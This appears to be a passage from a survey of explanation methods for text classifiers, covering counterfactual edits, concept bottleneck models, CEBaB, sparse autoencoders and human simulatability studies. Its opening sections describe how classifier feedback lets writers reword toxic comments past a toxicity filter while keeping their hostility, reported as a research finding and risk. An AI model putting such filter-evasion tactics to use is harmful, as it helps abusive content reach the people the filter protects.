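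Some participants understood the classifier rather well, and several noticed that it reacts more to particular words, including slang, than to meaning. One participant typed an affectionate sentence about a friend that contained a swear word, and it scored 100. A politely phrased hope that someone would not wake up tomorrow scored 2. The participant learned something about the model from these edits, although nobody would want to post them.

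### Less toxic to the classifier, more toxic to people

In the second study, 1,458 people rated the edited comments. The classifier still labelled 9.9% of the comments edited without RECAST as toxic, but only 2.4% of those edited with it. But on average, the human raters found the comments edited with RECAST more toxic than the others. Both sets kept the original meaning 60% of the time, so RECAST had not simply led people to preserve more of what they were editing.

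The likely reason is that RECAST makes it easy to swap one word and stop when the score drops. The classifier had learned from Wikipedia comments in which toxicity mostly meant explicit insults. Wright and colleagues give "you're smart for a girl" as an example of a demeaning remark with no toxic word in it. A writer who keeps editing to lower the score will tend to end up with remarks like this, whose hostility the classifier cannot detect. People without a score had to judge the comment for themselves, and more of them seem to have rewritten it.

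The comparison has weaknesses. Everyone edited without the tool first, so tiredness or boredom may have affected the later edits. Participants were also paid to reword other people's comments, rather than trying to get their own posts published. The tool did have one advantage, which was that comments edited with it were less likely to end up more toxic than they started.

Whether it is good to satisfy the classifier depends on the comment. One of the Twitter replies in the study, which the site's own filter had hidden, was a football fan's "Lol what rubbish!" followed by a friendly "mate". This is ordinary British English, so a rewording that gets it past a filter corrects a mistake. If the filter is right, as it would be for "Keep dreaming scumbag", a milder noun may get the reply published with its contempt intact, which helps the writer but doesn't serve the platform's purpose in having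 a filter.

An explanation that shows which edits change a classifier's verdict can also help someone game the classifier. Ross and colleagues warn that people could use MiCE to make small changes to hate speech so that a toxicity classifier misses it. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, four groups took part in workshops on building toxicity detection into a phone keyboard. The results suggest that some users might treat the toxicity score as a game or use it to validate their attacks.

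Wright and colleagues reply that people were already evading filters by trial and error, for example by writing "thyghgapp" for "thighgap" on Instagram. RECAST also withholds suggestions when it detects explicit hate speech, although this safeguard relies on the same kind of detection that a determined user is trying to beat. Wright and colleagues argue that hiding the classifier's behaviour would mostly hurt people acting in good faith, who could then neither fix a comment nor show that the filter was wrong. This seems right, but their own results show that good faith isn't enough, since these participants had been asked to make the comments less toxic. A platform that offers such suggestions would need some check on the reworded comments other than the score the writer has just lowered.

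### Language models as editors

A language model can now write edits on request without special training, but those edits may not change a particular classifier's prediction. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used three language models to edit texts so that a separate BERT classifier would change its prediction. If an edit fails, the language model tries again with feedback, which can include the classifier's confidence, SHAP scores and the language model's own criticism of its edit.

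The table compares results on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, for a single plain request and for iFlip with all three kinds of feedback. Similarity measures how close the edited text is in meaning to the original, and 1 means identical.

| Language model | Flipped, one request | Similarity | Flipped, iFlip | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 31% | 0.58 | 75% | 0.48 |
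| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 0.86 | 98% | 0.47 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 42% | 0.71 | 98% | 0.46 |

Feedback made the edits far more successful, but an article with a similarity of 0.46 has changed a great deal. This is partly because changing a few words can't turn a report about a war into one about sport. On film reviews, iFlip flipped 96% to 100% of labels at similarities of 0.80 to 0.90, whichever model and feedback it used.

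*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model used as a classifier can identify which change would alter its answer. The test used short descriptions of people and houses. Each had only two to four features, so the researchers could run every combination through a model and find the smallest change that flipped its answer. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, which newer models have since replaced.

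When asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest value of every feature 46% of the time, which produced a house with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to make changes too small to flip the answer. On a task about predicting income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, the models found the smallest change that worked 3% of the time with the first request and 15% with the second.

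An edit that is larger than necessary can still help a writer, who may be happy with a thorough rewrite that is sure to pass, but it is almost no help in locating the model's decision boundary. An edit that is too small to change the verdict misleads everyone who relies on it.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models edit ordinary text to flip their own predictions. With a plain request, the smallest model flipped 3% of its labels for film reviews, and the largest flipped 94%. Larger models also made a larger share of their changes inside passages that people had marked as evidence (54% for the largest, 33% for the smallest). The edits mostly stayed close to the original, but nobody knows the smallest possible edit to a film review, so this is a weaker test of minimality than the one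 with houses.

Asking a model to list the important words before editing made the edits smaller and closer to human evidence in 15 of 20 comparisons. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that listing the words also made the edits less faithful, but their tables don't really support that. Averaged over the 20 comparisons, the edits changed the verdict 63% of the time with the list and 62% without it. The rate fell with the list for some of the larger models, from 94% to 83% for the largest one on film reviews. The safer conclusion is that an edit can look more like human reasoning without being more likely to change the verdict.

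A high flip rate does not prove self-knowledge either. Any competent writer can make a negative review positive without knowing anything about the model that will classify it. A fairer test would compare a model's edits with another model's edits to the same reviews, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not run one.

People may also disagree that the label has changed. In *Truth or Twist?*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model edited sentences from film reviews to reverse their sentiment. About 86% of the edits worked according to the same model's labels, and 79% according to a separate BERT classifier's. Human annotators, looking at a sample of 45, put the figure at 42%. Across the whole study, which had 90 participants, even the best automatic judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points. The gap between classifier and reader seen with RECAST therefore also occurs outside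 toxicity and word-by-word suggestions.

### One edit or a range

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any user evaluation. Its own experiment used house prices rather than text. Each of the 236 participants saw an AI's price predictions with no explanation, with importance scores for the house's features, with a single counterfactual ("if the house had this floor area, the prediction would pass the threshold"), or with a counterfactual that gave a range for each feature.

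Participants first estimated the true price of a house while seeing the AI's prediction. Those given ranges did significantly better than those given no explanation, but those given single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) or importance scores did not. Participants given ranges also chose to rely on the AI more often in a later task, which helped them because its estimates tended to be better than their own.

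Röber and colleagues go too far in describing ranges as clearly superior, because the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. Single counterfactuals may have a smaller benefit that the study did not detect. Ranges improved people's decisions about houses when they could see the AI's predictions, but no explanation noticeably helped them predict the AI's output for a new house.

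A range makes sense for floor area but not for a word. The nearest equivalent for a text might be to show several edits together, some that flip the label and some that don't, so the reader can see roughly how much the text has to change. Polyjuice can already produce such a set.

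## Concepts instead of words: the CEBaB restaurant reviews

Suppose a classifier predicts two stars for a review that says "We waited forty minutes for a table". Word scores might highlight "waited", "forty" and "minutes", and the restaurant's owner would have to work out that all three are about the service. Another customer might complain about the service without using any of those words ("nobody came to take our order"). A concept explanation would give the effect of poor service on the predicted rating. This explanation applies to both reviews, and service is something the owner can change.

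### Changing only one thing about a meal

One way to measure that effect is to compare the predicted ratings of reviews that praise the service with those of reviews that criticize it. But restaurants with poor service may also have poor food, so the difference would mix the two. A cleaner measure needs two versions of one review that differ only in the concept:

effect of a concept = output(review with the concept changed) − output(original review)

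Automatic editors like MiCE change whatever flips the label, which may involve several concepts at once. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) instead had crowdworkers edit reviews by changing one concept at a time, either food, service, ambiance or noise. Each edit had a goal, such as making the service good, making it bad, or hiding what the customer thought of it. The 2,299 original reviews, which covered 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable, and their edits made 15,089 texts in total. Five people labelled the concepts in each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

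One original review reads "The food was average, but the service was terrible." Three of the five labellers took "average" as negative, and most raters gave the review two stars. The edited version says that the food was "above average", and most raters gave it three. To find the effect on a classifier, we run it on both texts and subtract. The probabilities here are invented:

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
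|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Edited | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Effect of better food | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.09 | +0.01 |

An explanation method has to predict the bottom row without seeing the edited review.

Some pairs change more than the intended concept. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" counts as negative about the ambiance, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" counts as saying nothing about it. The rating rises from one star to five, but most of that rise has little to do with ambiance because the edit changed the customer's whole opinion.

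Averaging over many pairs gives a concept's overall effect. The table shows how many stars the rating gains when a concept goes from negative to positive, for a BERT classifier and for the human raters.

| Concept | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two columns as well aligned. The order is the same in both, but service has about a 45% larger effect on BERT's ratings than on people's. The columns may not cover exactly the same pairs, so this difference is a reason to check the classifier rather than proof of a fault. Removing a complaint about service raised BERT's rating by 0.89 stars, while removing praise for service lowered it by only 0.45.

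### A simple baseline that was hard to beat

Most texts have no hand-edited versions, so explanation methods have to estimate these effects from ordinary texts. Abraham and colleagues compared the estimates with the true effects in three ways. Suppose a method predicts the effect in the example above at exactly half its size. The cosine distance, which depends only on direction, is 0. The size distance, which compares only the lengths of the two rows, is 0.21, and so is the L2 distance, which reflects both direction and length. If the method instead gets every size right but every sign wrong, the size distance is 0, the cosine distance is 2 and the L2 distance is 0.84.

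The baseline, matching, needs no theory of the network. To estimate the effect of better service, it finds a different review with the same food, ambiance and noise labels but good service, and subtracts the classifier's outputs. Here are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
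| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

S-Learner is nearly as simple as matching. It fits a logistic regression that predicts BERT's output from the four concept labels, then changes one label and measures how the prediction changes. CONEXP naively compares BERT's average output on all reviews with good service and all reviews with bad service. The other methods use the network's internal representations. INLP removes the information a linear classifier could use to identify the concept, and CausaLM retrains the network to remove the concept from its representations. TCAV finds a direction in the representations that separates texts with and without the concept, and measures how the output changes along it. ConceptSHAP divides the prediction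 among the concepts with Shapley values.

TCAV's estimated direction was no better than a random guess, and ConceptSHAP's was worse. Part of the reason they trailed matching and S-Learner is that those two methods are given the change to estimate and the review's other concept labels, which a separate model predicts. TCAV and ConceptSHAP produce the same score whether the service gets better or worse, so they could not have done well on this test. The result is still a reason not to read their scores as the effect of changing a concept.

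Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that CEBaB has only four concepts and short, simple texts, and that human edits are approximations. They built three synthetic datasets, for predicting workplace violence against nurses, detecting a disease and screening job applicants. GPT-4o writes each text from a list of concept values. To create a second version, a program changes one concept, updates any concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. In the hiring data, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change their degree. Comparing the two versions measures the total effect of gender, whereas CEBaB's editors had to keep everything else the same.

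Matching did best again, this time using a classifier trained on the same task to measure how similar texts were. Its average error was 0.34, and it ordered pairs of effects correctly 74% of the time. Edits written by a language model had an error of 0.55 and ordered pairs correctly 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. An earlier study had found the reverse on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits that CEBaB treats as the truth. The error for matching also varied with the model being explained. It was 0.16 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a later relative of BERT) and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

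Auditors can also use pairs like these to measure bias directly. In the hiring data, race affected GPT-4o's predictions less than the fine-tuned DeBERTa's (the changes in all the probabilities summed to 0.42, compared with 0.72 for DeBERTa). Toker and colleagues think GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic concepts. That doesn't fit the data on nurses, where race affected GPT-4o more than it affected any of the other four models.

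### Deciding through concepts

Another approach is to build a classifier that has to use concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores a fixed list of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores alone, usually with a weighted sum. This resembles an extracted rationale, but with concept scores in place of selected words.

The weighted sum makes corrections easy. In an invented example, a model predicts stars like this:

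stars = 3 + 1.0 × food + 0.8 × service + 0.4 × ambiance

The model scores each concept, such as service or ambiance, as +1, 0 or −1, and predicts the star rating from these scores. One review reads, "We waited forty minutes for the fireworks, and the staff kept our glasses full." The model scores ambiance as +1 but wrongly scores service as −1 because of the wait, so it predicts 2.6 stars. If a user changes the service score to +1, the prediction rises to 4.2. Explanations of ordinary classifiers don't allow this kind of correction, because changing the explanation does not change the prediction.

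Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had GPT-4 write the list of concepts. Suppose the list contains only food and atmosphere. A three-star review that praises both but complains of "limited choices on the menu" then looks identical to a five-star review that praises everything. The program shows GPT-4 such cases and asks for a concept that would separate them, and GPT-4 might propose "Menu Variety". The concept stays if it improves predictions on a sample of the training texts. After 30 rounds, GPT-4 scores every text on every concept and quotes a supporting passage, and a linear model learns the weight of each concept.

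The table compares the accuracy of this text bottleneck with that of three ordinary classifiers, mostly with about 250 training examples.

| Dataset | Text bottleneck | GPT-4, up to 10 examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.6 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 82.4 |
| SNLI | 86.4 | 86.8 | 86.4 | 51.2 |
| AG News | 86.0 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Patents | 46.4 | 47.4 | 60.4 | 48.8 |
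| Fake news | 75.5 | 84.2 | 95.0 | 84.6 |

GPT-4 is the fairest comparison because the bottleneck also uses it to read the texts. The bottleneck scores almost as high as GPT-4 on film reviews and SNLI, but about nine points lower on fake news. Ludan and colleagues think that tasks like fake news do not break down into separate concepts that a model can add up. GPT-4 also measured the fake news concepts badly. Its answers for the median concept matched those of crowdworkers 89% of the time on CEBaB, but only 55% on fake news. "Fact Checking" was one of the fake news concepts that proved hard to measure, and GPT-4 judged that a text could be fact-checked without access to outside sources.

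The list of concepts can itself reveal a problem. On SNLI, the list included "Hypothesis Truthfulness" and "Premise Verification", each of which concerns only one of the two sentences. A developer who saw these concepts would have good reason to suspect that the model can predict some labels without comparing the sentences.

Asking GPT-4 about every concept in every text is expensive. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid most of this cost:

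1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label, for example "Overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different label from the text.
4. A language model learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
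5. A linear layer learns to predict the label from the language model's concept scores, using as few concepts as possible.

| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Bottleneck without correction | Bottleneck with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

With the correction, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by at most about half a point. In a case study, Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, reasoning that standards for prices vary between people and places. This changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive, including one for a review that praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. Such control is useful for a platform whose ratings are meant to reflect only the food, though the predictions may match customers' own ratings less well.

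### When a concept score contains the label

The correction step closes most of the accuracy gap with the ordinary classifier, but it also makes the concept names less trustworthy. For example, in an invented positive review, "Wonderful food, though overpriced", the correction sets the score for "Overpriced" to zero because that concept belongs to the negative label, even though the customer used the word. The network therefore learns to score "Overpriced" highly only when the rest of the review also looks negative, so the score is partly a prediction of the label.

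The case study may show this. Removing "Overpriced" changed the labels of 2,726 reviews. A separate language-inference model found that 79% of these reviews clearly described something as overpriced. The other 564 apparently did not, though the inference model may have misjudged some of them.

Sun and colleagues also asked people to rate how well a concept's name matched the texts that most strongly activated it. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier kind of bottleneck. But raters who see only the strongest examples of "Overpriced" will see angry reviews about prices, so they cannot notice that the score stays low when happy customers mention prices.

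This problem is called leakage. The kind that matters most here is task leakage, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines as a predicted concept score containing more information about the label than the true concept value does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example with images, in which a model uses its score for "young" to record the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

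Graded scores make leakage easy. Suppose a network gives "noise" a score of 0.02 in bad reviews that never mention noise, and 0.04 in good ones. Both scores look like "not mentioned" to a reader, but a linear layer with a large enough weight can use the difference to predict the label. If a user sets both scores to zero, the prediction may change for no reason the user can see. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label. Rounding removes these small differences, but weaker leakage remains, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025).

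Accuracy does not reveal leakage, so researchers test for it separately. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests image models by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, so that the labels contain no information about the image or its class. If a model trained on these labels still classifies well, the information must be passing through the concept layer in some other way. An earlier design that uses graded scores leaked strongly. Sun and colleagues adopted that design's training objective.

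Ludan and colleagues' scores take only a few fixed values, and GPT-4 assigns them without any training on the labels, so they are unlikely to contain this kind of code. Their leakage is more obvious, because for 15% of the concepts GPT-4 was effectively asked to do the classification task itself. One of the most influential concepts for restaurant reviews was "Customer Recommendation", which seems very close to asking for the star rating. Another 25% of the concepts duplicated others.

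A longer list of concepts might reduce leakage. Bhan, Choho and colleagues use a small language model and no human labels to add concepts until the set is complete (*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*). But *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) points out that useful concepts in text are hard to list in advance because they depend on the task and the context.

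### Sparse autoencoders: finding concepts first and naming them later

A sparse autoencoder needs no list. It is a small network that looks for concepts inside a classifier that already exists. For each token, a layer of the classifier computes a list of numbers called activations. The autoencoder learns to rebuild them from a much longer list of features, nearly all of which must be zero:

cost = (activations − rebuilt activations)² + λ × (sum of the features)

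Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognizable kind of text. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a BERT classifier for AG News. It turned 768 activations per token into 6,144 features and allowed only eight to be active. One feature responded to sports statistics.

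There are too many features (6,144) to read through, so the tool SAEfarer ranks them by the classifier's predictions and mistakes. For instance, a developer can ask which features appear most often in technology articles that the classifier mislabelled as business. The tool then shows example texts that activate a feature, and the developer decides what the texts have in common.

Five PhD students tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning. Some activations were also hard to reproduce, because pasting a snippet into the tool did not always activate the feature that had responded to it in the full article. The rankings also show only correlation. A feature that often appears in misclassified articles may not have caused the errors, just as poor service may not explain a low rating if the food was also bad. *Unveiling Decision-Making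 in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to extract features that both make sense to people and strongly influence the label. Even with such features, people may not be able to audit a classifier, such as one that detects toxic comments.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, automated the naming of features. Their classifiers decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. To name a feature, they gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite snippets from ten documents, grouped by how strongly the feature responded, and had it describe the pattern in at most 20 words. To check the name, they gave the same model only the description and 50 documents, and had it predict how strongly the feature responded to each. They scored each name by the rank correlation between the predicted and real responses, discarded every feature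 whose name scored below 0.7, and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

The table shows F1 scores on texts like the training data and on two less familiar test sets.

| Classifier | Familiar texts | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Named features from that detector | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Named features from the original language model | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

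The features from the detector perform much like the detector, including its poor result on the COLING test. The features from the original language model, before any training to detect AI text, do far better on that test, but a classifier that uses them replaces the detector rather than explaining it. The improvement also may not be due to the sparse autoencoder. Dugan and colleagues cite earlier findings that classifiers using such features do only about as well as a linear classifier using the raw activations.

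A threshold of 0.7 is also less strict than it sounds, because a rank correlation of that size accounts for only about half of the variation in how strongly a feature responds. The linear classifier can use the other half too, which is a milder form of leakage. One way to check would be to edit a text so that only the named property changes, as CEBaB's crowdworkers did, and see whether the feature and the classifier's prediction change with it.

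The scores for names depend on how the test works. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two common versions. In detection, a model decides which texts should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activated it. The model might find the answer without using the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports a reassuring control for detection: swapping the names between features lowered one scorer's result from 0.803 to 0.504. But it also found that using passages stitched together from separate snippets inflated a score to 0.476, compared with 0.330 for ordinary passages.

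Dugan and colleagues used the same model to write the names and check them, so it may make the same mistakes in both steps. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models from different companies test each other's descriptions. Some of the test texts activate a similar feature but not the one being described, so a vague name such as "sport" would fail if the feature responds only to sports statistics.

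## Can people predict the classifier? A test of five explanation methods

People's predictions can test an explanation of a whole classifier, much as a language model's predictions can test the name of a feature. These tests of simulatability have two versions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the classifier's output for a new text. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text and the label the classifier gave it, then predicts the classifier's label for an edited version. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used both to compare five explanation methods.

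### Explanations that give away the answer

Three earlier studies asked people to predict the classifier's output on the same items that the explanations covered. This makes the task trivial for many explanation formats. A LIME display includes the predicted probability, so someone who reads "0.93 positive" can predict a positive label without understanding the classifier. HEDGE's human test had the same flaw.

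People can predict the classifier's output well without any explanation if the classifier is usually right, as in HEDGE's test. If they can skip texts, a rule that covers very few of them may look excellent because people answer only when it applies.

Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to avoid these problems:

1. People study 16 examples with the correct labels and the classifier's predictions.
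2. They predict the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new items.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the output for the items from step 2 again.

The result was the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. Participants had to answer every item and could not look back at the examples. The classifier was wrong on half of the items, so always choosing the correct label would score 50%.

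The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. The explanations covered only the original texts. Half of the edits changed the classifier's label.

In the forward test, every group got explanations in step 3, so part of any improvement could come from studying the examples a second time rather than from the explanations.

### Rules, similar cases and a path to the other label

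LIME was one of the five methods. Another was Anchor, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is a set of words that almost guarantees the label as long as the text contains them:

P(same label | altered text keeps the anchor words) > τ

The altered texts are variations of the original, and the user chooses the threshold τ. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the classifier will label a document containing "delve" as "machine" in 70% of cases.

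A prototype explanation shows the most similar known case. Hase and Bansal built a classifier that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares it with 40 learned prototypes for each label:

score(label) = the largest value of exp(−distance²) among that label's prototypes

Suppose the nearest positive prototype is 0.5 away and the nearest negative one is 1.2 away. The scores are 0.78 and 0.24, so the label is positive. The explanation shows the nearest prototype and up to six words that contributed most to the similarity. Like an extracted rationale, this format requires a new classifier, but the new classifier was almost as accurate on film reviews as the ordinary one (80.6% compared with 80.9%).

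The fourth method shows a path across the decision boundary. It generates 10,000 altered versions of a text and picks the one that flips the label with the fewest changed words. It then makes the changes one at a time, starting with those that affect the classifier's score least, and shows the score after each step. The fifth method, Composite, combines the other four.

### Changes too small to measure

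The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses. Half of the conditions used sentences from film reviews, and the other half used tabular data about people, from which a classifier predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the film-review classifier's output 62.7% of the time. The table shows how much each explanation method changed this accuracy, with the forward and counterfactual tests combined.

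| Method, film reviews | Change in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | .83 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 | .70 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | .42 |
| Path across the boundary | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 | .76 |
| Composite | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 | .49 |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but two other results in the study are. LIME raised accuracy on the tabular data by 11.3 points (p = .014). When Hase and Bansal combined both kinds of data, prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (p = .032), although accuracy in the forward test fell by 2.6 points. They suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the text in question.

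The experiment was too small to show that explanations of text classifiers don't help. Each combination of method and data had only about four tests, so the intervals are wide. At the precision of the prototype result for film reviews, a true improvement would need to be about 14 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 4-point improvement as reliably would take roughly twelve times as much data. This experiment would usually have missed a 4-point improvement, which could matter to someone who checks a classifier's decisions every day.

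The two significant results need similar caution. Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data, then regrouped the responses to test the same methods on two kinds of task. Correcting for the ten comparisons in either grouping would lower the significance threshold from .05 to .005, and neither result meets that threshold. Significant effects in small studies also tend to be overestimates, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

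### "Bittersweet" becomes "teary"

Individual items better show why an explanation helps or fails. The classifier gave a positive label to "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The label stayed positive when "Mostly just bothers" replaced the opening words. Among people who saw LIME or prototypes, correct answers rose from three out of six to five out of six. LIME showed that "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, outweighed "sucks". The prototype was another piece of faint praise: "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget."

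No method helped with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" switched the label from positive to negative. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so its rule did not apply once that word was replaced. LIME gave all three replaced words weights below 0.04, so removing them should barely have mattered, and it had no weights for the new words. Both explanations described why the original was positive but not what would make it negative.

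The edit is also poor English. A program chose the replacements from words with similar meanings, and Hase and Bansal acknowledge that some of the results would never appear in a real review. A person might understand how the classifier treats real reviews and still fail to predict what it does with "devoid events".

### Ratings that don't track understanding

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, although it raised accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the system's output for the edited text correctly. For film reviews, the estimated difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 ranged from a 2.9-point decrease to a 5.2-point increase, so a modest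 relationship is still possible.

Schoenegger and colleagues adapted the forward test to detectors of machine-generated text and found a clearer mismatch between perceived and actual usefulness. People have little intuition about what such detectors respond to, so the researchers made the task feasible by choosing pairs of documents with similar explanations. Participants rated LIME as the most useful method, but it made their predictions worse, while SHAP helped them most.

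An explanation may be unhelpful because it is unfaithful, or because it is faithful but hard to use. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating a classifier whose rule they knew. Its inputs were artificial time series, so the 200 participants could not rely on everyday knowledge. Highlights had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the part of each series that determined the label.

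Participants predicted the classifier's labels less accurately when the highlights were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some people predicted the labels well above chance. Participants' ratings corresponded to their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This is a serious problem for ratings, because users of a real classifier cannot check whether its highlights are fully correct. Some people also predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a good simulation score does not guarantee that someone has understood the rule.

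### Proto-lm and the labels of its neighbours

Prototypes seem to do much better in *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023), which adds a layer of them to a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa. Each prototype belongs to one label, and training pulls texts towards prototypes of their own label and pushes them away from the others. A final layer predicts the label from the text's similarity to every prototype. Since a prototype is a list of numbers, the explanation shows the closest training text with the same label in its place.

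The added layer had little effect on accuracy. With RoBERTa-large, Proto-lm classified 95.8% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model, though it was slightly less accurate on some other tasks.

For the simulation test, three crowdworkers judged 50 examples from a version of SST and 50 from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With prototypes, workers matched the model's decisions 90.0% of the time on SST and 92.0% on QNLI, compared with 87.3% and 90.3% with LIME.

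This test had the flaw that Hase and Bansal had tried to eliminate. The sample questionnaire shows a review, says that the model decided by matching it with five similar reviews, and gives the label of each one. All five are positive, so a worker can predict the model's answer just by counting labels. The labels seem to have strongly influenced workers, because those who saw randomly chosen prototypes matched the model only 42.3% of the time on SST, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

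Xie and colleagues also did not balance the items by whether the model was right. Their best model was 97.0% accurate on SST, so people could match it almost every time just by judging the reviews correctly. The 2.7-point lead over LIME is a difference of four judgements out of 150.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) still uses this design. Participants classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, then saw explanations of the same texts and predicted the model's output. The researchers chose texts on which the models were 80% to 90% accurate, so choosing the correct label usually predicted the model's output.

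### Language models as participants

A careful human study is expensive, and even 39 tests were too few. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the participants with language models. GPT-4o mini read examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without concept explanations, and then predicted the classifier's output on new texts that had no explanations. The researchers could test 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanation methods and other settings for about $7, which is less than one of Hase and Bansal's participants earned in half an hour.

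The savings have a drawback. When GPT-4o mini could see the real label names, explanations made no clear difference, apparently because the model classified the texts on its own. Explanations clearly helped after the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with placeholders such as "Class_0".

In their 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the class names creates a different problem. They added a sham explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted class. It beat every real concept method, even though the simulator could learn from it only that Class_0 means "surgeon", not how the classifier recognizes surgeons. An explanation may therefore score highly because it reveals the hidden names, much as Proto-lm's neighbours revealed the label.

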